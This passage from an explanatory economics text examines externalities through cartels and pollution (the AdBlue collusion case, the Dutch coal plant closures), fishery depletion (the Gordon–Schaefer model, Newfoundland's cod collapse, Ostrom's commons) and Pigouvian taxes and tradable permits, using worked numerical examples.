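The worked example leaves out that a cartel's restraint also changes who produces. OPEC's members have much of the cheapest oil. When they produce less, other countries pump more from costlier fields, which usually take more energy to exploit and yield heavier oil that is harder to refine. A barrel of oil from Saudi Arabia accounts for about 0.54 tonnes of carbon dioxide over its life, and one from the United States for about 0.63. Asker and colleagues found that this shift offset only a small part of the benefit from burning less oil.

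OPEC does not account for the whole estimate, because the hypothetical competitive market also lacks the taxes, subsidies and other distortions of the real one. Oil left in the ground this year can also be pumped later, so the cartel may mainly have delayed emissions. Asker and colleagues explicitly do not recommend OPEC as climate policy, and they did not estimate what it cost consumers or how much wealth it moved from oil importers to exporters.

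The two-firm case shows that firms can restrict output without forming a cartel. *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?* examines the electricity market of Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland in 1999, just after its restructuring. Firms that could influence the price cut their emissions by about 20 percent, relative both to other firms and to their own past. New environmental rules took effect in the same year, and changes in costs explain about two-thirds of the reductions in pollution, so market power explains at most a third.

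### Colluding to stay dirty

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which harm people who breathe the air near roads. Carmakers can remove much of this pollution by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Removing more of the pollution uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

According to the European Commission (2021), Daimler, Volkswagen and BMW agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks that would need refilling only every 10,000 kilometres. JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021) reports that the carmakers' frequent technical meetings continued until October 2014. They had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and they colluded to avoid competing over it. The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had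 revealed the cartel. DieselNet describes the decision as the first EU cartel decision based only on restricting technical development, with no price fixing or dividing up of customers.

In the worked example, bystanders gained because the cartel made fewer units, each as harmful as before. The carmakers instead agreed on how harmful each car would be, and their agreement didn't reduce the number of cars to offset the extra harm. If competition would have lowered the harm per unit from 30 to 25, an agreement that prevented this at an output of 80 would increase the total harm to bystanders by 400.

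Nobody knows how much cleaner the cars would have been without the agreement. The European Commission treated the conduct as capable of restricting competition "by its very nature", so it did not have to measure the extra pollution. The difference may have been small, since drivers get little of the benefit of a cleaner exhaust and have to deal with the extra refills. But one carmaker might have advertised cleaner cars to win customers, and the agreement freed the others from that worry.

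Economic theory gives some reason to think that such agreements are worse for bystanders than price fixing. *Green Agreement in the Electricity Market* (Noviello and Tey, 2021) summarises work by Schinkel and Spiegel (2016) and others on markets where firms sell distinct products. Firms that coordinate their sustainability efforts choose the lowest levels of sustainability and charge high prices. Firms that coordinate output but still compete on sustainability invest more in it. A greener product wins some of its customers from rivals, and firms that choose sustainability levels together have no reason to spend money taking customers from each other. Firms that coordinate only output do have a reason, and it is stronger because high prices make each customer they attract more profitable.

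### The Dutch coal plants

In 2013, as part of a national energy agreement with 47 signatories, including the government, Dutch electricity producers agreed to close five coal-fired plants from the 1980s, three in January 2016 and two in July 2017. The plants made up about a tenth of the country's generating capacity, and closing them would have reduced pollution. No producer wanted to close a working plant while its rivals kept theirs open, so they proposed to close them together.

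The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the competition regulator, concluded that the plan would probably break the law. Dutch and EU law prohibit agreements that restrict competition, but an agreement is exempt if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote technical progress, give users a fair share of the benefits, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave a substantial part of the market competitive.

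ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* estimates that closing the plants would raise wholesale electricity prices by about 0.9 percent between 2016 and 2021, costing Dutch users €75 million a year. The closures would also prevent emissions of 1,500 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, 2,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide and 100 tonnes of fine particles a year, which ACM valued at about €30 million in total.

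The plants' carbon dioxide emissions would fall too, by 4.7 million tonnes a year, but ACM gave this almost no weight. European power stations need a permit for each tonne they emit, and ACM assumed that someone else would use the plants' unused permits to emit the same amount. If total emissions had fallen and ACM had counted the full benefit, a value of about €10 a tonne would have been enough to close the €45 million gap.

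Critics objected that ACM had ignored much of the good the plan would do. Henk Don, a member of ACM's board, replied that ACM had not judged whether closing the plants was socially desirable. In *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, he explains that the benefits had to compensate the buyers who would pay more for electricity, so benefits to anybody else could not count. Otherwise producers could choose a public interest and charge their customers for it. Weighing customers' losses against other people's gains was a political decision, which the government could make by passing a law.

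This test would also rule out the cartel in the worked example. Even if every bystander were also a buyer, those people would lose 2,400 from the higher price and gain only 1,200 from the reduced harm. Total welfare rises by 400 because the firms gain profit that buyers do not share. A test that counts only effects on buyers can also rule out agreements that would greatly benefit people outside the market, who bear the external costs.

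The government took the decision itself. The minister of economic affairs explained in a letter to parliament, *Duurzame ontwikkeling en beleid* (2014), that greater environmental benefits would not have saved the plan, because the state could get the same result in other ways, which made the restriction unnecessary. Moving the old plants into a single company that would close them would also have failed, because the change would have been cosmetic. The minister instead proposed a legal minimum efficiency for coal plants of 38 percent from 2016 and 40 percent from July 2017. The oldest plants achieved 37 percent. One company, Delta, refused to support the proposal, but the standard did not require its consent.

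All five plants closed in 2016 and 2017. Closing them under a public rule would have affected electricity prices in much the same way as closing them under a private agreement. The main difference was that an elected government had decided the benefit was worth the price.

Noviello and Tey later re-examined the case in a master's thesis and concluded that ACM had probably been wrong to oppose the plan. They compared prices before and after the closures and used other methods to value the emissions cuts. Their price estimate is weak evidence because their model allows a separate price level for each year, which makes it hard to distinguish the effect of the January 2016 closures from everything else that changed that year. Their argument about carbon dioxide is more serious because the value of cutting emissions depends on climate policy, which can change after a regulator decides.

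### Sustainability agreements under EU law

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements, which have aims such as reducing pollution. A good aim does not exempt an agreement from competition law, but many of these agreements do not restrict competition. Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines* gives two examples: a shared database of suppliers with sustainable or unsustainable practices, as long as nobody has to buy from particular suppliers, and an awareness campaign that does not advertise particular products.

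The guidelines offer what Colangelo (2024) calls a "soft safe harbour" for common standards, such as a promise to stop using a certain material. Firms can be fairly confident that a standard is lawful if it meets several conditions. Among other things, joining must be voluntary, and members must remain free to do better than the standard, a freedom the German carmakers gave up. The standard must also either not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or cover firms with no more than 20 percent of the market.

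Agreements that do restrict competition must still meet the same four conditions as the Dutch coal plan. The Commission now accepts a broader range of benefits, including buyers' satisfaction in knowing that a product does less harm to others. It also counts benefits to society at large, but only if the buyers make up a substantial part of the group that benefits. Drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel, for instance, also breathe the cleaner air. Benefits to people downstream who never buy the product do not count on their own, so the guidelines keep the main limit that Don described. Colangelo reads them as a cautious confirmation of the Commission's traditional position.

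A column published by PYMNTS (2023) complains of mixed signals and reports that some companies have publicly said the guidelines discourage them from considering any cooperation with competitors on sustainability. In July 2025 the Commission gave more specific advice in a favourable letter to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group, which wanted to join other operators in buying battery-electric vehicles for moving containers and setting minimum specifications for them. According to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*, most container-moving vehicles still run on diesel and operators were reluctant to invest in electric ones. The Commission is also revising its merger rules. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that the new rules will explain how environmental "resilience" can count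 in a merger's favour, but merger rules do not cover agreements between firms that remain separate.

Supporters of wider exemptions argue that competition itself stops firms from cleaning up. The filter in the worked example shows how this can happen. A competing firm that fitted it alone would have to charge 21 instead of 20, and would lose the buyers who cared only about price. If all the firms agreed to fit it but still competed in every other way, buyers would lose about 80 and bystanders would gain 2,400. A law could achieve the same, but governments can be slow, and their laws may not reach producers abroad. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competition law and sustainability initiatives* (2019) points out that competition law in the Netherlands had obstructed initiatives with broad support in society.

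Opponents reply that firms would choose a weak standard, or use the meetings to collude on something else. In 2011 the Commission fined a cartel of laundry detergent makers €315.2 million. ACM's *The assessment of anticompetitive practices as a result of sustainability initiatives* (2013) notes that the cartel had operated under the pretence of an environmental standard for the industry. An agreement to fit a filter is easier to defend than an agreement to produce less, because it does not need a high price to work. But the firms would still decide which filter to fit, and an exemption would give them no reason to choose a better one than required.

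Blocking an agreement does not always prevent the improvement it was meant to bring. ACM also objected to the Chicken of Tomorrow, a plan under which Dutch supermarkets would all have stopped selling the most intensively farmed chicken. When it reviewed the market in 2020, it found that the supermarkets had gone beyond the plan's welfare standards without any agreement. Shoppers could see a welfare label on the packet and choose between shops, so each supermarket could benefit from doing better than its rivals. Households buying electricity from a shared grid could not reward a producer in this way for closing a coal plant.

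## Why do rivals deplete fisheries and other shared resources, and who bears the loss?

Rivals deplete a shared fishery because fishers each keep all the fish they catch, while the loss from having fewer fish left is shared among them all. Much of the damage therefore falls on the fishers, whose catches shrink and whose profits vanish. People who never fish can also lose, and an agreement among fishers may not help them.

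### A fishery in numbers

The usual explanation is the Gordon–Schaefer model, which grew out of a survey of Prince Edward Island's fisheries that Scott Gordon carried out for the Canadian government in 1951. He found that landings had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2023, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), Gordon traced most such problems to the fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent", meaning that no revenue is left over after paying for boats, fuel and labour. Three years later, the American biologist Milner Schaefer supplied a proper account of how fish populations grow.

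Flaaten (2011), in *Fisheries Economics and Management*, derives the model from the fish upwards. A stock of *X* tonnes grows each year by

*F*(*X*) = *rX*(1 − *X*/*K*),

where *K* is the largest stock the waters can support and *r* is the growth rate when fish are very scarce. A small stock adds little because it has few fish to breed, and a stock close to *K* adds little because food and space run short. Suppose *r* is 0.4 and *K* is 1,000 tonnes. Growth then peaks at 100 tonnes a year, when the stock is 500 tonnes.

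The yearly catch is *H* = *qEX*. *E* is fishing effort, which might be the number of boats working full time, and *q* is the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes. If *q* is 0.01, each boat catches 1 percent of whatever is there. The stock holds steady when the catch equals the growth, which happens when

*X* = 1,000 − 25*E* and *H* = 10*E* − 0.25*E*².

Each extra boat reduces the stock by 25 tonnes. The catch rises with the number of boats up to 20 and then falls.

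If fish sell for 10 a tonne and a boat costs 20 a year to run, including what its crew could earn elsewhere, a fishery with *E* boats makes a total annual profit of 80*E* − 2.5*E*². Under open access, new boats keep arriving until that profit is gone. This happens at 32 boats, when the stock is down to 200 tonnes, the annual catch is 64 tonnes, and revenue and costs are both 640. A sole owner would run half as many boats (16), keep a stock of 600 tonnes, catch 50% more fish (96 tonnes) and make a profit of 640.

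Nobody in the open-access fishery has a reason to leave. One more boat would catch about 2 tonnes, which sell for 20 and just cover its costs. But the fleet's total catch would fall by about 6 tonnes, so the other boats would lose 8 tonnes, an external cost of 80.

A tax of 40 per boat would reduce the number of boats to 16, because 40 is the loss a boat imposes on the others when 16 are fishing. The tax would raise 640, which equals the sole owner's entire profit. The fishers would still make no profit, so they have little reason to ask for the tax even though it would save the fishery.

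Under open access, even measures that seem helpful do harm. The remaining stock, 200 tonnes here, equals the cost of a boat divided by the price of fish and by *q*. A subsidy that halved the cost would halve the stock to 100 tonnes and cut the catch from 64 to 36 tonnes. Fish-finding equipment that doubled *q* would have the same effects.

The sole owner in this example values future profits as much as present ones. An impatient owner would leave fewer fish in the water, and one who cared only about this year's profits would fish the stock down to the same 200 tonnes that remain under open access.

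### From one fleet to many

Most fisheries lie between these extremes, with a limited number of companies or countries fishing the same stock. Suppose *n* identical fleets each choose their own effort and take the others' as given. Another boat earns its fleet 80 − 2.5*E*, but lowers the profit on each boat the fleet already has by 2.5. Each fleet has *E*/*n* boats, so the Nash equilibrium is where

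80 − 2.5*E* = 2.5*E*/*n*, which gives *E* = 32*n*/(*n* + 1).

| Fleets | Effort | Stock | Catch | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 600 | 96 | 640 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 467 | 99.6 | 569 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 360 | 92.2 | 410 |
| 10 | 29.1 | 273 | 79.3 | 212 |
| Open access | 32 | 200 | 64 | 0 |

The formula has the same form as the one for competing manufacturers, but collusion can have the opposite effect on buyers. Manufacturers who form a cartel sell less, whereas ten fleets that agreed to fish like a sole owner would eventually land more fish, 96 tonnes a year instead of 79. Buyers would get less fish while the stock recovered.

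Folmer and Norde argue that fishing countries can get from the Nash equilibrium to a sustainable catch, without any of them losing, by all cutting their effort in the same proportion. In the example, two fleets that each went from 10.7 boats to 8 would each raise their profit from 284 to 320. But either fleet could then gain by cheating. If one went back up to 12 boats while the other stayed at 8, it would make 360 and the other would make 240.

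Fear of retaliation may prevent cheating, as it does in a price-fixing cartel. Hannesson finds in *Fishing as a Supergame* that when fish move freely, threats can sustain cooperation among only a fairly small number of parties. Cooperation has better prospects with migrating stocks whose growth depends on how many fish each party leaves behind.

### People who do not fish

The fishers impose the lost profit of 640 on each other, so it is a mutual external cost. Workers in a fish-packing plant also suffer when the catch is 64 tonnes instead of 96. Part of their loss may be a pecuniary effect, if the business goes to a plant elsewhere. But in a village with no other employer, people may have no work at all, and nobody else gains from their loss.

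Later generations inherit the smaller stock. With the numbers above, the fish would take about four and a half years without fishing to grow from 200 tonnes back to 600, but real stocks can take far longer. Fishing also affects other species, including birds and whales that eat the same fish or get caught in the gear.

A sole owner would ignore these people and animals, as the manufacturers' cartel ignored its bystanders. If each boat caused 40 in harm to people outside the fishery, perhaps by damaging a seabed that others value, the best number of boats counting that harm would be 8, but the owner would still run 16.

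### The collapse of Newfoundland's cod

European boats fished for cod off Newfoundland and Labrador for almost five centuries. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (2021), by Rebecca Schijns and colleagues, puts the catch at 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes a year until the 1950s. Trawlers then arrived that could freeze their catch and stay at sea for months. The catch reached about 810,000 tonnes in 1968. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, lists twelve countries besides Canada that fished there that year, led by Portugal, Spain and the Soviet Union. The twelve took about 690,000 tonnes and Canada took about 120,000.

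Rivalry explains this first collapse well. No country could keep the others out, and the others could catch any fish that one country spared. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*, the harvestable cod stock fell by 82 percent between 1962 and 1977. An international commission had begun setting quotas, but they were so high that the fleets failed to fill them.

In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Only about 3 to 5 percent of the cod were usually outside that limit, so one government now controlled nearly the whole stock. Schijns and colleagues write that a new and heavily subsidized Canadian trawler fleet then replaced the foreign ones, although in the model, control by one government should have solved the problem. They estimate that the stock could have sustained catches of around 200,000 tonnes a year at the time,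 but Canada's quota was 266,000 tonnes for most of 1984 to 1988.

Government scientists had advised quotas of roughly that size because they greatly overestimated the number of cod. They relied partly on commercial trawlers' catch rate, the amount of fish caught for a given effort. In the model this is *qX*, so it can rise with *q* even when the stock does not. Baird and his co-authors, who worked for the fisheries department, explain that the trawlers' catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet had become more efficient. Research surveys suggested a smaller stock, and the scientists usually settled on a figure midway between the two estimates. Then the 1986 survey came in unusually high, which made the higher estimate seem more believable.

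Later work showed that the 1986 stock had been only about 60 percent of the scientists' estimate. Canada's policy was to catch about 16 percent of the fishable stock each year, but a quota based on that estimate would have taken about 27 percent of the actual stock. Small-boat fishermen near the shore had been reporting fewer and smaller cod, but the department's scientists paid more attention to the trawlers.

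By early 1989 the scientists had found their mistake and recommended a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister chose 235,000 instead, to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size", according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament. The fishery supported some 31,000 jobs. When a review panel called for a deeper cut in 1990, the government declined.

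Between 1989 and 1991 the boats caught about 622,000 tonnes, compared with the 375,000 they would have caught in three years at the recommended 1989 level. The excess of nearly 250,000 tonnes was large relative to the spawning stock, which scientists estimated at about 400,000 tonnes in 1988 and between 72,000 and 110,000 in 1992. Catch and spawning stock aren't directly comparable, because boats also catch fish too young to spawn, but the extra fishing clearly contributed to the decline. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work.

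The scientific errors are hard to separate from the political ones. Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich argue in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that nonscientific influences interfered with how the fisheries department conducted and reported research. In *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), Probe International, a group that favours property rights in fisheries, mainly blames politics, including the subsidies that kept people in an overcrowded industry.

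Foreign boats kept fishing just outside the 200-mile limit, where the international body's rules were easy to ignore. Canada estimated that they took about 49,000 tonnes in 1991, compared with a Canadian catch of about 120,000. This added serious pressure to a shrinking stock, but Canada controlled most of the fishing.

Natural causes may also have contributed. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) notes that the water was extremely cold and that capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. It estimates that the cod's natural death rate rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. Even without fishing, a rate of 0.4 would kill a third of the adult fish in a year, and a rate of 2.5 would kill more than nine-tenths.

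Schijns and colleagues reply that the cod had lived through similar cold from the 1850s to the 1930s with no noticeable effect on catches. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman found no drop in the number of young cod joining the stocks of Atlantic Canada, contrary to one theory of the collapse. Heavy fishing probably left the cod less able to survive a few bad years. Rivalry between countries had brought the stock to its 1977 state, but much of what happened afterwards resulted from a single government's errors and decisions.

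The cod took more than thirty years to recover enough for the government to reopen the commercial fishery, in 2024. In its 2026 assessment, the department classes the spawning stock as healthy and estimates it at 542,000 tonnes, about a third of the 1.6 million tonnes estimated for 1962. The department acknowledges that its benchmarks for a healthy stock are lower than they used to be, which makes the recovery look better than the numbers of fish alone would justify.

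Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy* reports that the quota started at 18,000 tonnes and rose to 38,000 a year later. In June 2026 the government raised it again, to 59,000. Critics quoted by ILR Today said this ignored scientific warnings and would bring the total catch, including recreational fishing, to more than 65,000 tonnes. Government projections give the stock a 44 percent chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026 if boats take about 64,000 tonnes a year, and a 21 percent chance if nobody fishes.

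### Fish stocks around the world

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) classed 37.6 percent of the world's assessed fish stocks as overfished in its 2026 report, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The sustainable share was 62.4 percent, down from 64.5 percent two years earlier. MSC (2026), which certifies sustainable seafood, notes that the FAO used a new method and examined more stocks, so some of the decline may not be real.

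Larger stocks tend to be in better shape. Sustainable stocks supplied 72.6 percent of the assessed catch by weight. The FAO's report attributes this to better management of large, productive stocks, which are worth spending money on. Manuel Barange of the FAO told Mongabay that illegal fishing is a problem but "the biggest problem is insufficient management of fisheries".

### Hardin's herders and Ostrom's villages

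Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets the full proceeds from selling it, while all the herders share the loss from the extra grazing. Each one therefore keeps adding animals until the grass is gone. Hardin wrote that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", and thought the remedy was private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

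Hardin seems not to have connected this with Gordon's work on fish. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay influential but "conceptually flawed". He objects that Hardin blamed free will in a world of limited resources and overemphasized coercion, when earlier economists had already analyzed the problem in terms of property rights. The essay also did not distinguish a pasture open to anyone from one a village owns together. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons.

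The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied places where users had managed a shared resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes Törbel, a Swiss village whose rules from 1517 allowed residents to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. The limit was easy to check and kept the herd in proportion to what the village's land could produce.

Another of Ostrom's cases is Alanya, on the Turkish coast, where about a hundred fishermen had been fighting over the best spots. In the 1970s they began drawing lots for the spots each September. Each day after that, every boat moved one spot to the east, and from January they moved west, so everyone got a turn at the good places. A fisherman who arrived at his spot and found somebody else there was sure to complain, so the rule took almost no effort to enforce. But the system did more to stop the fighting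 and wasted effort than to limit the total catch. Ostrom also described Turkish fisheries, at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where the fishermen had not managed to organize.

Elinor Ostrom drew eight design principles from cases in which users had managed a shared resource for a long time. It should be clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries are. The rules should suit local conditions, and most of the people subject to them should be able to help change them. Monitors should answer to the users or be users themselves. Penalties should start small and grow with repeated offences, and there should be a cheap way to settle disputes. Outside authorities should respect the users' right to make rules. Large systems should consist of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

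Ostrom found these principles by studying communities that had lasted, which leaves open whether the principles were the reason they lasted. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked them against 91 later studies and found them well supported. This is evidence that the principles are correlated with success, but it doesn't prove that adopting them will save a failing commons. They would also have been hard to apply to cod in 1968, when trawlers from thirteen countries were following the same fish across the open ocean.

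Experiments test some of the principles more cleanly. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight people repeatedly decide how much to take from a shared resource. Their game has the same mathematical form as the fishery above, so eight rivals in Nash equilibrium should earn 40 percent of the largest possible profit. Participants who could invest heavily but could not communicate earned only 21 percent.

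A single discussion raised this to 55 percent, although no one could enforce what the group agreed. A standard model of selfish players would not predict such a large gain from talk alone. When participants could pay to fine each other but could not talk, they earned 37 percent before fines and fees and 9 percent after them. Groups that talked once and chose to adopt a system of fines earned 93 percent before fines and fees and 90 percent after them, because they rarely used the fines.

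### What a well-run commons can leave out

Ostrom's principles give a say to the people who use the resource. In Törbel and Alanya, those people also suffered when others took too much. People downstream or offshore who are harmed but do not use the resource have no say, and Ostrom's first principle helps to exclude them. In the experiment, only group members lost points, so it could not show what the eight members would agree to do to an outsider.

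Maine's lobster fishery is one of the best-known examples of fishers protecting future catches through self-restraint. Lobstermen cut a notch in the tail of an egg-bearing female before throwing her back, and anyone who catches her later must release her too. They have long defended local territories against outsiders and have supported limits on traps and on the size of lobster they may keep.

The ropes that connect lobster traps to buoys on the surface can entangle North Atlantic right whales, of which fewer than 400 remain. A lobsterman gains nothing from sparing a whale, and changing the gear costs money. Being organized had made the lobstermen good at protecting lobsters, and it also made them effective opponents of stricter federal rules to protect whales. In December 2022, Congress postponed new rules until the end of 2028. Lobstermen argued that nobody had traced a right whale's death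 to Maine gear, but in 2024 federal investigators identified rope from a dead young whale as Maine lobster gear.

### Individual transferable quotas

Governments can also end the race to fish by dividing up the catch. Under individual transferable quotas, a regulator sets the total catch for the year and gives each boat owner or company a share, which they can sell or lease. Regulators use the same kind of tradable permit to limit air pollution.

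In the worked example, the regulator would set the total catch at 96 tonnes a year and keep the stock at 600. Each boat would catch 6 tonnes a year at a cost of 20, or about 3.33 a tonne. Since fish sell for 10 a tonne, the right to catch one tonne would be worth about 6.67, and the rights to all 96 tonnes would be worth 640. The tax would have raised the same amount, but under a quota the money goes to the quota holders. Boat owners who receive their quota free are likely to prefer this to a tax.

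Boats still race each other for fish when regulators limit only the total catch. Alaska's halibut fishery closed each year once boats had caught the total, so crews rushed to catch as much as they could first. By the early 1990s, the season in the main areas had shrunk to two or three openings of about a day each. Boats went out in bad weather, and buyers had to freeze most of the fish. After individual quotas began in 1995, the season lasted about eight months.

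Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish*, matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted catch shares, which include individual quotas, with a similar fishery that had not. Comparing each pair before and after the change, they found strong evidence that catch shares lengthened fishing seasons.

It is hard to tell whether quotas protect fish stocks. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined catches from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had adopted individual transferable quotas. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below a tenth of its past maximum. By 2003, fisheries with these quotas were about half as likely to be collapsed as the rest.

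A low catch can mean that the fish are gone, that a regulator is protecting them, or that buyers have lost interest. The fisheries with quotas were also mostly in rich countries with capable governments, such as New Zealand, Iceland and Australia, which might have looked after their fish anyway. Costello and his colleagues compared similar kinds of fisheries to reduce this problem, but they could not fully separate the benefit of dividing up the catch from the benefit of having a well-enforced limit on it with their data.

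Studies that measured fish stocks more directly found smaller benefits from catch shares. Essington (2010), in *Ecological Indicators Display Reduced Variation in North American Catch Share Fisheries*, found that catch shares made fisheries steadier from year to year but did little to change the average size of the stocks. Melnychuk and colleagues (2012), in *Can Catch Share Fisheries Better Track Management Targets?*, found that these fisheries kept closer to the limits managers had set, with no clear gain in the amount of fish. This roughly fits the theory, because the size of the stock depends on the total catch, which the regulator still chooses.

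The cod collapse supports this reading. In the early 1980s, Canada began giving each offshore fishing company its own quota, known as an enterprise allocation. The companies then had less need to race each other, but the total quota was far too high.

Boats can move, which also weakens comparisons between fisheries. If owners who sell their quota take their boats to a neighbouring fishery, that fishery gets worse, and the one with quotas looks better by comparison. Cunningham, Bennear and Smith (2016), in *Spillovers in Regional Fisheries Management*, found signs that New England's catch-share programme for cod and other bottom-dwelling fish had pushed fishing into waters further south. If so, the programme's members shifted part of their problem onto other fishers.

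Quotas can also hurt crews and coastal towns. In the worked example, the gain comes from using 16 boats instead of 32, and much of the cost of a boat is labor. The lost jobs count as a saving under the model's assumption that crews can earn as much elsewhere. When individual quotas came to the Bering Sea crab fisheries in 2005, the fleet catching red king crab shrank from about 250 boats to about 90 in one year. Abbott, Garber-Yonts and Wilen (2010), in *Employment and Remuneration Effects of IFQs in the Bering Sea/Aleutian Islands Crab Fisheries*, found that far fewer people had jobs afterwards. Those who stayed worked longer seasons and many earned more over the year, but crews received a smaller share of the catch's value as boats paid to lease quota.

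When an owner sells quota to someone in another port, the fish plant and boatyard in the seller's town lose business and have no say in the sale. Carothers, Lew and Sepez (2010), in *Fishing Rights and Small Communities*, found that Alaska's small, remote fishing villages had lost a disproportionate share of their halibut quota through such sales. Regulators can reserve some quota for communities or limit who may buy it, but each restriction gives up some of the savings that trading was meant to bring.

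The first recipients of quota shares also get for free a valuable asset that later entrants must buy. Two Icelandic fishermen who had fished without a quota challenged this arrangement before the United Nations Human Rights Committee. In 2007 the committee found Iceland's system discriminatory because it had in effect made the shares the permanent property of those who were fishing in the early 1980s, even though the law called the fish stocks the common property of the nation.

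## When has putting a price on the harm worked, and when has it failed?

Pricing a harm has worked best where a government could measure what each polluter emitted and kept the price in place for years. It has achieved much less where the price was far below the cost of the damage, where big polluters were exempt or could move, or where voters turned against it. Most of the evidence comes from air pollution, which governments have priced on a large scale since the early 1990s.

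### The Pigouvian tax

A Pigouvian tax makes polluters pay for the harm they do, though the money goes to the government, which may or may not pass it on to the victims. To find the right tax, suppose a plant emits *E* tonnes when emitting is free. Reducing that by *a* tonnes costs the plant *C*(*a*), and each further tonne costs more to cut than the one before. Economists call such cuts abatement. The tonnes that the plant still emits do *D*(*E* − *a*) of damage to bystanders. The total cost to society is *C*(*a*) + *D*(*E* − *a*), which is lowest when

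*C*′(*a*) = *D*′(*E* − *a*).

The left side is the cost of cutting one more tonne, and the right side is the marginal damage, meaning the damage that tonne would do. Cutting it is worthwhile as long as the cost is less than the damage.

An owner who ignores bystanders cuts no emissions. If the government charges *t* for each tonne, the owner's costs become *C*(*a*) + *t*(*E* − *a*), and the owner minimises them by cutting until *C*′(*a*) = *t*. A tax equal to the marginal damage at the best level of emissions therefore leads the owner to that level. This assumes that the plant has competitors, since taxing a monopolist for the full damage can reduce welfare. If every tonne does the same damage, the government doesn't need to know what abatement costs. Otherwise it needs a rough idea, to estimate where the marginal cost of abatement equals the marginal damage.

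The tax also makes competition work in bystanders' favor. In Bartling and Weber's laboratory market, a tax of 60 points on each dirty sale, equal to the bystander's loss, would far exceed the 10 points a firm saved by producing dirtily. Dirty firms, rather than clean ones, would then lose customers, even if nobody in the market cared about bystanders.

### Two plants with different costs

Suppose two plants each emit 100 tonnes, and the government wants them to cut 80 tonnes between them. Plant A is modern, and its marginal cost of cutting emissions is *a* dollars after *a* tonnes, so the tenth tonne costs about $10 and the fortieth about $40. Plant B is older, and its marginal cost is 3*b* dollars after *b* tonnes. Summed over every tonne cut, the cost is *a*²/2 for A and 3*b*²/2 for B.

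| | A cuts | B cuts | A's cost | B's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 40 | 40 | $800 | $2,400 | $3,200 |
| Tax of $60 a tonne | 60 | 20 | $1,800 | $600 | $2,400 |

Under equal cuts, B spends $120 on its last tonne, while A could cut another for about $40. Having A make that cut instead saves about $80 and leaves the air just as clean. Shifting cuts from B to A keeps saving money until both plants have the same marginal cost. The tax achieves this because each plant cuts emissions until the next tonne would cost more than $60 to cut. The 80 tonnes of cuts then cost $800 less in total than under equal cuts, and the government doesn't need to find out which plant is the modern one.

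The tax is cheaper for the country than an order to make equal cuts, but it costs the plants' owners three times as much, so they can be expected to lobby against it. They pay $9,600 in total, of which $2,400 is for abatement and $7,200 is tax on the 120 tonnes they still emit. The $7,200 isn't a cost to society, since the government can spend it or use it to lower other taxes. If each tonne does $60 of damage, the tax also equals the harm that the plants still do.

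### Fixing the quantity instead

The government could get the same result by issuing 120 tradable permits, each good for one tonne. Suppose it gives each plant 60 free. Without trading, each would have to cut 40 tonnes. But B would pay up to $120 to avoid cutting its last tonne, and A would cut another for a little over $40, so both gain from trading. They stop when A has sold 20 permits and their marginal costs are equal, at $60. If that is also the price of a permit, A spends $1,800 on abatement and receives $1,200 from B. Compared with equal cuts, A is $200 better off and B is $600 better off.

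The plants would make the same cuts if the government gave all the permits to A, or sold them, and only the distribution of money would change. Selling them at $60 would raise the same $7,200 as the tax, while giving them away leaves that money with the plants. Industry therefore likes free permits, as boat owners like free fishing quotas.

Free permits can also give firms a reason to emit more if they know beforehand that recent emissions will determine their share. Pigou describes a similar weakness in the Irish courts that set farm rents, which took a farm's recent output into account. After two brothers divided a farm into halves of equal value, the courts cut the good farmer's rent by 7.5 percent and the bad farmer's by 17.5 percent.

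### Prices against quantities

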